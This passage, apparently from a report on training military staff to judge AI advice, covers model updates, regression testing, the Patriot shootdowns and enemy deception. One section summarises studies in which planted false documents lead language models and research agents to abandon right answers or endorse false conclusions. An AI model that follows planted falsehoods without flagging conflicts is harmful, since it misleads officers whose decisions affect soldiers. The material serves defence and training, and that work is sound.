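Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test the effect of updates. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Players could instead have the correct answer computed for them, but this earned nothing. The researchers had assigned the true answers at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, only which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

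Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. Another group received a compatible update, after which the AI might fail only on small blue squares. A third group received an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects the AI had previously judged correctly. The compatible update improved players' results, but players who received the incompatible one did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate AI.

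A player who knew the old boundary perfectly would earn $3.20 per 100 objects by accepting the 80 right answers. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors would fall on objects she had learned to accept. If she kept her rule, she would then accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earn $0.20.

Players recovered because they saw the result of every decision and could learn the new boundary. A staff officer seldom sees such results, so she could misjudge the model for longer after an incompatible update. The model's errors are also unlikely to follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", so the new boundary would be harder to learn.

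She might hope to notice the update from a change in the model's explanations. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested this with online participants who judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default. The model highlighted the two features that most influenced each prediction. In the mushroom experiment, the researchers announced an update after 15 cases, then varied how much the explanations changed but gave every group the same predictions.

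Participants noticed the new explanations, but there was no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often they followed the advice. When they knew something about the subject, their stated trust rose or fell with how well the explanations matched what they already believed. A new model that explains a plan in familiar staff language might therefore gain an officer's trust without being any more accurate. The experiment can't show whether a changed explanation helps people spot changed errors, because all the groups saw the same errors.

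People can also misjudge an update when they see the old and new versions side by side. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025, *Assessing Policy Updates*) analysed the choices of 280 people who corrected a simulated agent as it collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system selected a new version of the agent. Most participants, warned that updates could make the agent worse, then watched both versions and chose one.

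One group watched the two versions on the board they had just corrected. When the new version was worse across a set of 18 boards, this group chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, less often than chance. Another group watched the versions on a board where their scores differed most, and chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations. Like the first group, an officer who tries a new model on yesterday's plan may see an improvement there and miss a decline elsewhere.

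An announced update may still make people more willing to change their habits. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied chat logs from a public website where users could choose GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4. Users generally settled into a few ways of wording their requests within three to five sessions. But when 246 of them moved to GPT-4, their wording varied again, about as much as when people first start using a chatbot.

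The first few sessions after an update may therefore be a good time to teach new error cues. However, the logs record how people worded requests, not whether they accepted wrong answers. These users had also chosen the new model themselves, so they knew it was different. An officer who isn't told about an update would not have that reason to experiment.

### Distrust that outlives the fault

Users can also keep guarding against a fault after an update has repaired it. In *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in the logistics industry, where an algorithm temporarily malfunctioned. People relied on it less, and their joint performance with it fell. The damage did not fully disappear after the algorithm worked normally again.

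The drop in reliance was not entirely harmful. The failure encouraged people who had relied heavily on the algorithm to put more effort into evaluating and improving its recommendations. Some of them may have been accepting too many recommendations before. A manager who tries to restore the old level of reliance after a repair could therefore undo a useful lesson.

In the 100-question example, the officer still checks 15 annex answers after the update, though 12 of them are now right. At five minutes a check, she spends an hour confirming correct answers. If she rejects annex answers outright, she discards 12 of the model's 92 right answers, which is under-reliance of 13%. A fully compatible update would not prevent this waste. She needs to be told about the model's improvement on annexes as well as any areas where it has become worse.

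### How often newer language models lose right answers

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) covers five updates from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of language models. It reports the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong. The compatibility scores below are 100% minus that share.

| Test | Compatibility across the five updates | Change in accuracy, in points |
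|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 71% to 75% | −1 to +14 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76% to 97% | +3 to +36 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 45% to 95% | +2 to +32 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 75% to 90% | +1 to +18 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86% to 90% | +2 to +15 |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 2 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but Qwen 3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

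Some of these losses are probably due to luck. The old Qwen model answered fewer than half of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and some of its right answers must have been guesses. Cacioli reduced this problem by asking each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, performance reliably improved on 11.0% of questions and reliably declined on 10.3%, while overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%.

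The losses also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 became worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 became worse at law and better at the other three. A military lawyer who switched to Qwen 3 because of its higher average score might well have received worse advice. The evidence is weaker for Qwen than for Llama, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many declines as Cacioli observed in Qwen.

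These percentages do not apply to the models a headquarters would use in late 2026. Both studies tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (a measure of size) without a mode for reasoning at length, and the leading models are much more accurate. A more accurate model has fewer errors that could be new. If all the new version's errors fall on cases the old one got right, compatibility is as low as it can be:

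lowest possible compatibility = (old accuracy + new accuracy − 100%) ÷ old accuracy

For the doctor's software, which went from 95% to 98% accuracy, the minimum is 93 ÷ 95, or 98%, even if every remaining error is one the doctor has never seen before. A unit should therefore also check what share of the new version's errors are new. In the 100-question example, that share is five out of eight.

### When higher accuracy is worth stale cues

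For an officer who never checks the model's answers, a model with fewer errors is the better tool, even if some of its errors have moved. In the example, she goes from 85 right answers to 92.

For an officer who keeps her old cues, only the errors she does not check affect the result. The update helps her if

(unchecked errors after the update) × (average loss from each) < (unchecked errors before it) × (average loss from each)

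The new version makes five errors outside the annexes. If each error does the same harm, the update helps her only if the old version made more than five errors there, so she stands to lose more if she could catch more of the old version's errors. Suppose eight of the old version's 15 errors had concerned annexes and seven had not. She would have had 93 right answers before the update and 95 after it. But if her old cue covered all 15 errors, as in the original example, she already had 100 right answers, and no gain in the model's accuracy can improve on that.

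A very accurate model could also save time by making her checks unnecessary. Fifteen checks take 75 minutes. If she stopped checking the new version, eight errors would get through, so stopping would save time only if each error wasted less than about nine minutes.

The objection is stronger once she has learned the new boundary, because the new version leaves her only eight errors to catch instead of 15. A large gain in accuracy is therefore most valuable to a unit that can quickly find the new error cues and teach them before the next release.

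### Training a model to keep its right answers

Developers can make updates more compatible by changing how they train the new version. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which grows as its answers get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

A higher λ penalizes new errors more heavily relative to old ones. The researchers tried this on models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. Ordinary training had produced surprisingly incompatible updates. In one case the new model was more accurate overall but kept only 40% of the old model's correct predictions. With the added penalty, the researchers could at first raise compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further could make the model less accurate.

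Making the new model imitate the old one worked less well, partly because the new model also learned the old one's mistakes. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists other approaches, including combining several models and capping the rate of new errors during training. For language models, Cacioli cites an add-on that reduced new errors by up to 40%. In the 100-question example, a 40% reduction would leave three of the five new errors.

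Protecting an image recognition model's old answers on categories it has already learned may leave it worse at new ones, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, which comes closer to local compatibility, but the benefit varied widely between users in its tests.

An army that buys access to a commercial model usually cannot retrain it, but could require the developer to report compatibility on military cases before an update.

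### Keeping the old version

Version pinning means continuing to use one version after the developer has released another. In the example, it keeps the officer at 100 right answers with 15 checks. The unit has to pin the whole service, because keeping the same weights doesn't prevent changes in retrieval or routing. The unit also gives up the new version's improvements, and when it does switch, its officers may have to learn the effects of several updates at once.

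A compromise is to use the new version for most questions and send the riskiest to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this on three combinations of update and test, choosing 10% of questions to send back based on signals such as the new model's confidence or how far the two versions diverged. The better signal in each case caught between 29% and 40% of the new errors. With the divergence signal, overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one case, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly.

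Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, and the signals require access to the model's internal workings, which commercial services rarely provide. The arrangement would also complicate training, because an officer would face two patterns of error and might not know which version had written her summary.

### Telling users what has changed

Users may not realise that a model has been updated unless they are told. *What Lies Beneath?* (2025) reports an online experiment and a diary study with facial recognition software for identifying people in historical photographs. Users had difficulty noticing updates, even though the updates affected their behaviour and performance. They also developed conflicting theories about what had changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls the wider problem "update opacity".

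The officer needs to know which checks to add and which she can relax. A notice that accuracy has risen by seven points would help her little and might make her less careful. In the example, a useful note would include an instruction to start checking load limits, a warning that one annex answer in five is still wrong, and pairs of outputs in which the old version was right and the new one is wrong. The experiment by Solomon and colleagues suggests choosing pairs that differ sharply, instead of whatever the user last worked on.

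Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users is enough on its own. Updates may come too often, and it is often impossible to summarise how a model's errors have changed in terms people can understand. The five new errors might have nothing in common that an officer could recognise. Anyone writing an honest note about the update would then have to say that errors can now occur anywhere, and the unit would need to check more widely or use the old version.

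### Testing updates on the unit's own cases

Writing the note requires finding the errors first. A regression test runs the new version on cases the old version answered, to find right answers that have become wrong. Public test scores are a poor substitute because, as Zhao points out, two users of the same software can encounter its faults at very different rates. A logistics cell and an intelligence cell would need different test cases.

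Zhao also distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often faults will occur in use. A unit needs both. Cases involving difficult river crossings may expose a new weakness quickly, but they will exaggerate the error rate for ordinary work. To estimate that rate, the unit should draw cases at random from its past summaries and keep those results separate from the results on difficult cases.

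Small tests can miss a change. If compatibility is 94%, a test of 20 cases that the old version got right has about a 70% chance of revealing at least one new error. With 50 cases, the chance is about 95%. Finding one error doesn't show where the others are. Testing 200 cases would reveal 12 new errors on average, which might be enough to see whether they cluster in load limits or in the main text.

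One run per case is not enough either. When Cacioli compared single answers from the two Llama versions with the results of ten runs, the single answers missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for good reliability, so a unit with 200 cases would have to score 600 summaries.

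Checking 600 summaries at five minutes each would take 50 hours. The unit can shorten the work by recording in advance which conditions each summary must contain. A clerk who needs one minute to compare a summary with that list could finish in ten hours. Running a smaller set every week would also give the unit a chance of catching an unannounced update.

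## Unfamiliar wartime conditions and enemy deception

Officers' training can stop fitting a model in wartime, even if the model's version stays the same, because war changes the model's inputs. Some inputs differ from those in the model's training data and the unit's exercises because of new enemy equipment, unfamiliar terrain, or a radio network failure that leaves reports in fragments. Opponents also use deception, shaping inputs so that a wrong output looks sound.

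Unfamiliar conditions or enemy deception could stop the officer's column at the river. If the engineers' report arrives without its last page, the model may leave the condition about the bridge out of its summary. If the enemy has damaged the bridge and arranged for several reports to describe it as sound, the model may summarise those reports accurately. The officer can then trace every claim to its source, as her course taught her, and find nothing wrong.

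### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, classifies the objects its radar detects, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and a false ballistic missile track led to the F/A-18 shootdown. The published findings don't point to enemy deception, so this case concerns unfamiliar conditions.

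Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, later reviewed the Patriot friendly fire incidents for the Army. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "trusting the system without question" in the Patriot community, and crews that practised routines more than judgment. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operator training never covered this. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills crews needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

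In Iraq, those crews faced very few missiles and many coalition aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, counted 9 engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It concluded that the software and training suited heavy missile attacks but fit these conditions poorly.

Even if the software's accuracy stays the same, its alarms deserve far less trust when missiles are rare. As a made-up example, suppose it recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, so that 41,000 flights produce about four false alarms. If the enemy fires 900 missiles, fewer than 1 alarm in 200 is false, and it is sensible for a crew to obey every alarm. If the enemy fires only 9, almost a third of the alarms are false.

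The crews' trust served them well against real missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Training crews to suspect every alarm might have saved both aircraft but also let a missile through.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this improvised check created a new way for the system to fail. Radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the system fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

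### How much of the blame belongs to training

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, judging that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board gave more weight to other failures than to training. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky. The board also warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Inadequate training probably contributed to both losses, but better training alone might not have prevented them. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide about the Tornado, and because its links to other units were weak, it had little information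 that could contradict the software.

There was more agreement about what crews should practise. The board called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and Hawley wanted "tough cases" that would stretch crews' understanding of the system. The Army added incidents like those in Iraq to its courses and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications.

Training crews on a surprise from the last war seems to have prepared them mainly for that surprise. Hawley reports that in a later test of new software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. The crews had not met their training objectives beforehand, however, so the test provides little evidence of what good training could achieve. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

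Under-reliance also carried a risk. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews then needed specific permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that. No more missiles came, so the restriction caused no harm.

### Whether people notice that the data are unfamiliar

A staff officer has minutes to check a model's output where a Patriot crew has seconds, but one experiment suggests that she may still rely on the model more when it is dealing with something new. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that people in Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) relied on a model more when the data differed from its training data, although it performed worse there. Perhaps people also find unfamiliar cases hard and rely on the model when they are unsure.

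Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) are more hopeful, because they think people have more to add on cases unlike the model's training data. They propose testing human-AI teams on such cases, such as young defendants when a model that predicts reoffending has learned only from older ones. But an officer in wartime can add something only if she recognises the case as unfamiliar and knows enough to correct the model.

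*Warnings and Endorsements* tested how people adjust an AI's predictions on familiar and unfamiliar data. The best strategy was to make larger adjustments on unfamiliar data, but participants adjusted the two kinds of case too similarly. When the cases were mixed, participants' answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible answers than those of people who saw only one kind. A warning on unfamiliar cases reduced this distance by 35% on average, and combining the warning with a message that endorsed familiar cases reduced it by 49%.

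Such warnings could help a headquarters when a report involves new equipment or has an unusual format. They would be much less useful against deception, because a well-made false report looks ordinary. The software would not flag the report and might even endorse it.

### How deception defeats a learned cue

Suppose the officer has learned that a summary is probably right when two well-sourced reports agree on its main claims. The value of that cue depends on how often wrong summaries have it too:

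odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of right summaries with the cue ÷ share of wrong summaries with the cue)

In her exercises, 80 of every 100 summaries were right, or odds of 4 to 1. The cue, agreement between reports, appeared in 90% of the right summaries and 30% of the wrong ones, so its presence raised the odds that a summary was right to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance. She therefore checks only the summaries without the cue. This example assumes that her check uses evidence from outside the reports and always exposes an error. The table shows how her rule performs when only the cue's frequency among the 20 wrong summaries changes.

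| | Wrong summaries with the cue | Summaries she checks | Errors she catches | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 6 of 20 | 22 | 14 | 30% |
| Novel conditions | 12 of 20 | 16 | 8 | 60% |
| Deception | 19 of 20 | 9 | 1 | 95% |

Unfamiliar conditions weaken the cue, much as a model update can, but nobody has arranged the errors to get past her. Her rule is still better than checking 16 summaries at random, which would catch about three errors. Under deception, her training steers her away from the errors, so her nine checks catch one, while nine random checks would catch 1.8 on average.

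An opponent can guess what the officer's course taught, because almost any army would tell its staff to prefer clear, well-sourced reports that agree with one another. The opponent could also exploit what the staff already expect. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get little feedback judge a model partly by how often it agrees with them. A false report that confirms what the officer already believes would therefore also make her more willing to rely on the model.

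### What false documents do to language models

The model might protect the officer if it could recognise a false document, but tests give little reason to count on that. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one statement in a text so that it supported a wrong answer, then measured how often models abandoned an answer they had previously got right. Models did so 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points more often when told to give the documents priority than when they could also use their own knowledge.

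A unit may well give its model that instruction to discourage it from inventing facts, but the instruction also makes a planted falsehood more effective. Dropping it would hardly help with the bridge, because the model could not have learned the bridge's condition this morning from its training.

False conclusions can also enter long research reports. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) tested agents that search for documents and write reports, and counted the reports that endorsed a false conclusion. The source's apparent authority and the style of presentation made a substantial difference, but misleading documents beyond the first had little effect. Safeguards before and after the research reduced these endorsements but did not eliminate them. An officer therefore can't assume that a claim in a long report rests on more than one document.

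*WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer to staff work, with 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested though no longer Anthropic's newest, scored 0.84 with normal information and 0.48 when 40% of the intelligence was contradictory. Models tended to follow one account arbitrarily and ignore the conflict, so the officer gets no warning of it. If two patrols disagree about the bridge and the summary repeats only one report, she sees a confident claim with a genuine source. Missing information also lowered scores sharply, so broken reporting can do similar damage even without enemy action.

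According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of language models in intelligence work, a verified report would have to let readers trace every claim to a source and see where sources disagree, and an analyst would have to check it for hostile content. None of the studies it reviewed demonstrated a system that fully met this standard. Newer models may do better, but these tests scored the models' own work, so they don't measure how many of the errors a trained officer would catch.

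### Whether exercises can prepare a staff for deception

A sceptic could argue that they can't:

1. Officers learn from an exercise to recognise the kinds of false report it contains.
2. Instructors can plant only the deceptions they have thought of.
3. A capable enemy will study how staffs check reports and choose deceptions that pass.
4. Therefore, the deceptions officers meet in war will be ones they have not learned to recognise.

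Some evidence suggests that people learn to handle only the failures they have met. In the Berlin experiments, students who had practised with an aid that overlooked faults still accepted its wrong diagnoses, and Patriot crews still struggled when tests departed from the script. But an exercise can also teach an officer what to do when nothing looks wrong. For example, she can ask for evidence from a source the enemy would find hard to reach, even if she hasn't recognised the deception.

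Instructors' limited imagination matters most when they write every false report in advance. In an opposing-force exercise, some participants play the enemy and try to win. They can plant false inputs, see which ones the staff rejects and try something else. Defcros News' *China's War Planners View AI as a New Tool for Deception* describes a Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert in which the Blue Force's strike on the Red Force's artillery appeared to succeed, but the Red commander had deceived the attackers. The exercise illustrates how a live opponent can surprise people who already expect a fight, though one episode cannot show whether the Blue staff became harder to fool.

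The sceptic also assumes a very powerful enemy. A real enemy has limited time, knows only part of what a staff will check, and risks a mistake with every extra source it has to falsify. The sceptic's conclusion may be true of some deceptions without making exercises useless. Practice against a live opponent could reduce the number of deceptions that succeed, although this research does not show by how much.

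A school could compare two ways of preparing staffs for deception by training some on prepared false reports and others against a live opposing team, then testing both groups against a new opposing team. The test should include surprising but true reports to measure under-reliance too, because an enemy can also benefit from a staff that distrusts everything. A US military official told Defense One (2026) that "AI has made deception scalable" and that this would undermine confidence in all intelligence gathering.

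### Warning signs that are hard to fake

Agreement between reports remains useful if the reports are independent. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) points to a standard rule for combining independent sources of known accuracy, which amounts to multiplying their odds. If a bridge is as likely to be damaged as sound, and each observer is right 80% of the time, one report that it is sound makes the odds 4 to 1 that it is. Three such reports make the odds 64 to 1 if they are independent, but the odds stay at 4 to 1 if two of them only repeat the first.

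| What lies behind the three reports | Odds that the bridge is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent observers | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| One observer, whose report two others copied | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| An enemy who would have produced them either way | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The officer reads the same three reports in every case. To tell the cases apart, she needs to know who saw the bridge, when, and whether anyone was repeating somebody else. If a model merges the reports into one sentence that omits these details, she should ask it to list the original observer for each claim and then check the reports herself.

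Physical confirmation gives the officer evidence that does not depend on the documents. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, points out that the US military's AI platforms are only as good as their inputs. Images can also mislead. Defense One (2025) reports that Chinese companies sell camouflage and inflatable decoys that can trick AI-enabled surveillance. A drone and a satellite might both photograph the same decoy, so their agreement would not show her that the object is real. An engineer who inspects the bridge and measures what it can carry is much harder to fool.

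A four-soldier patrol that takes three hours uses 12 hours of soldiers' time. With three independent reports, the bridge has about a 1.5% chance of being damaged, and the patrol is worth sending if an error would waste more than 780 hours. If two of the three reports are copies of the other, the threshold falls to 60 hours. A column of 300 soldiers would lose that much time by waiting 12 minutes at the river. The calculation leaves out the danger to the patrol, which the commander has to weigh against the danger to a column stranded in the open.

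## Teaching error patterns or teaching a habit of checking

An engineer who measures the bridge gives the officer a sound answer no matter which model wrote the summary. The rule about annexes worked only while the model kept dropping conditions from them. Course designers therefore have to decide how to divide time between teaching error cues like that one and teaching a habit of checking.

The argument for the habit goes like this:

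1. An error cue describes one version of a model.
2. Versions change, and so do the conditions in which a staff uses them.
3. A checking habit does not depend on the version.
4. Training should therefore teach the habit.

The second premise holds for most units, but only partly for a unit that keeps one version for a whole deployment. While nothing changes, it is hard to do better than a good cue. In the 100-question example, the officer's rule caught all 15 of the old version's errors with 15 checks. The other two premises are only partly true.

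### Which error patterns people can learn

A cue is useful only if people can learn it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the same game as in their study of updates, but kept the AI unchanged and varied how complicated its errors were. Players scored higher when one rule, such as "red and square", described all the errors than when it took two. They generally scored lower when the objects had more features.

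Even a simple rule took time to learn. One player's AI failed on every small circle. She first learned to override it on the red ones, but kept accepting its answers on the blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

Inconsistent errors were harder to learn. When the AI was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects that fit the rule and never on the others, players' choices improved with practice. When it was wrong on 85% of the objects that fit and 15% of the others, the share of players choosing correctly stayed close to 50%. The game's heavy penalty for accepting a wrong answer may explain part of this, because accepting the AI's answer on the other objects earned only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when the AI was never wrong on them. Each condition had 25 players. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, so ordinary users may learn more slowly.

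The updated model in the 100-question example has a less distinct error pattern than any in the game. It gets 20% of annex questions wrong and about 6% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, someone would have to check about 90 answers of each kind. An officer who reads ten answers a day, 15% of them about annexes, would need 12 working weeks to see 90 annex answers.

The best current models' errors are even harder to learn as patterns. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Yet each of the five got at least one right answer in every family, so their errors didn't reveal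 a kind of question they always got wrong. An officer who sees a model read one annex correctly or incorrectly can't assume it will do the same with the next.

The errors did form a pattern on a coarser scale. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, though this share depends partly on how many questions used pictures. The figure pools models from several companies, so "check anything the model read off a map" might remain a useful cue through many updates. The first premise is therefore too strong, since some cues point to weaknesses that current models share. The error rates don't apply to staff work, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

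People also pick up some cues more easily than others. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 45 people machine translations of spoken French. Participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator, at a cost, before another program used the text to answer a question. They quickly learned to spot incomplete or unnatural sentences. They were worst at using the topic as a cue, even though most of the faulty translations were about sport and most of the sound ones were about science.

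A summary that omits a condition may still read well, so the cues that people learn most easily are little help to the officer. If a model does badly on one kind of plan, an instructor should tell her, because she may not learn this from experience.

Research offers little further guidance on which patterns to teach. *Navigating AI Errors* notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI error. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies of how people understand AI systems, describes the field as fragmented and says researchers have not yet revisited it for modern systems.

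### What a stale cue is still worth

If checking an answer always reveals any error in it, the officer who follows the old rule and checks the 15 annex answers will still catch three of the updated model's eight errors. Checking 15 answers at random would catch 1.2 on average. Checking every answer would catch all eight but take almost seven times as much work. An out-of-date cue can therefore be much better than choosing answers to check at random.

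She misses the other five because following the old rule also meant accepting everything else. A course can reduce the damage from model updates by teaching cues as places to check first, without implying that other answers are safe.

A stale cue is better than random checking only while the answers it flags are wrong more often than other answers. A model update could reverse that, and so could an attacker who knows the cue.

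The officer can't check every answer, so a checking habit needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. One rule that doesn't depend on the model version is to check the answers that would do the most harm if they were wrong. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers are high-stakes, meaning that an error in any one of them would waste 40 hours of staff time, while an error in any other answer would waste half an hour. Three of the high-stakes answers are about annexes. Both among the answers about annexes and among the rest, high-stakes answers are as likely to be wrong as the others. Each check takes five minutes.

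| What the officer checks | Number of checks | Time spent | Errors caught, of 8 | Staff time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 answers at random | 15 | 1 h 15 min | 1.2 | 10 hours |
| The 15 annex answers (old cue) | 15 | 1 h 15 min | 3 | 25 hours |
| The 20 costliest answers | 20 | 1 h 40 min | 1.6 | 64 hours |
| The annex answers and the costliest | 32 | 2 h 40 min | 4 | 65 hours |
| Everything | 100 | 8 h 20 min | 8 | 67 hours |

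Checking the answers where an error would waste the most time catches about half as many errors as following the old cue but saves more than twice as much time. Checking the other 80 answers as well would take 6 hours 40 minutes and save only about 3 hours.

These savings depend on the invented costs. If every error did the same harm, choosing answers to check by cost would be no better than choosing at random, and the old cue would work better. Before the update, the cue was also much better than cost at finding errors. Checking the 20 answers where a mistake would cost the most would have caught only three of the old version's 15 errors.

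The cue still helps when time is short. If the officer had time to check only ten of the 20 costly answers, she would save 32 hours on average by choosing them at random. If she started with the three about annexes, she would save 40.

### Proposals for building the habit

Even a good rule for choosing checks is useless if the officer stops checking, as people tend to do with a reliable tool. The third premise is therefore incomplete, because an officer's willingness to follow the steps of a checking habit may well depend on how reliable the current version seems, even if the steps themselves are the same for every version.

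*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes an account of how people learn to check during practice in which they use an AI's verdict to judge whether evidence supports a claim, then read a correct explanation from another source. The theory assumes that people learn a rule for judging evidence mainly by trying to apply it themselves, and that each genuine attempt teaches the same amount whatever prompted it.

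An officer can often complete an exercise by copying the model's answer, but some exercises require her to check. Instead of asking whether a summary is right, an instructor could ask which of three changes to the plan would make the summary wrong: a later start for the engineers, a different company in the lead, or a new refuelling point. She couldn't copy the answer from the summary, so she would have to find out what the crossing depends on.

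When an exercise leaves checking to her, the theory predicts that she will check less as the assistant seems more reliable. It describes her belief with a formula:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (k + verdicts seen)

Here k is the number of verdicts that the initial statement counts for in her estimate. Suppose an instructor says the model is right 90% of the time, and k is 10. After 30 right verdicts in a row, her estimate would rise to 97.5%. The warning would have lost most of its effect, so she would need to encounter some errors, or exercises that she can't complete by copying.

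Trattner simulated people practicing with an assistant under four conditions, then simulated a test without it 90 days later. Those who believed the assistant was always right checked 16% of its claims. Those who expected errors but saw none checked 40% and scored 2.4 percentage points higher on the test than the first group. People checked 57% of claims when the assistant did make errors and 100% when the exercise required a check, and they scored 3.6 and 5.8 points higher than the first group.

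These figures follow from the model's assumptions and parameter values, so they are not evidence that people learn this way. The prediction that a warning alone will help is particularly doubtful, because most of the students in the Berlin experiments who had only heard a warning missed the first fault that their aid overlooked. Researchers would need about 530 people in each condition to show that doubt about the assistant makes a difference of less than 2 points once checking is required.

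The theory also doesn't explain how the officer would recognise which check a new plan needs, and it doesn't cover practice without correct feedback or everyday use where errors go unnoticed.

A companion proposal, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), describes how to measure the lasting effects of practice. It would randomly assign people to see an AI's verdict first, to judge the evidence before seeing the verdict, to practise without AI, or to do no further practice. One or two weeks later, everyone would judge new claims without AI.

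The measured benefit of practising with AI depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. The AI practice has helped, but no more than ordinary practice. If the AI also raises scores while it is available, Trattner calls this extra benefit over ordinary practice "verification on loan".

The protocol is untested as a whole. The paper draws on an earlier study to show why its distinctions matter, but that doesn't validate them. A military school would also have to add a test with the model present and sometimes wrong, because the delayed test measures how well officers judge claims without the model, not how well they judge its advice.

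### When a habit becomes distrust

Teaching people to check may only make them suspicious. In another of Trattner's simulations, the simulated people became more cautious without learning anything. Their accuracy fell by 9.8 points on claims they should have accepted and rose by 4.3 points each on claims they should have rejected and claims the evidence couldn't settle. Average accuracy across the three kinds of claim fell slightly.

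People may also check indiscriminately because they don't know enough to choose what to check. In the French experiment, participants with only basic French did not learn where the translations failed and tended to request more professional translations. The 15 people whose software highlighted likely errors got more questions right than the 15 who had no extra help (70% against 65%), but they sent so many highlighted sentences to the translator that their scores were lower after deductions for using the translator (39 against 47).

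A staff officer needs subject knowledge to check a summary. Suppose the engineers' annex gives a bridge's load limit without mentioning tanks. If she doesn't know what a tank weighs, she may open the right page, read the number and still accept a faulty summary. She also needs to understand the plan to judge which errors would be serious. A checklist can supply some of this knowledge, but only for problems its writer expected.

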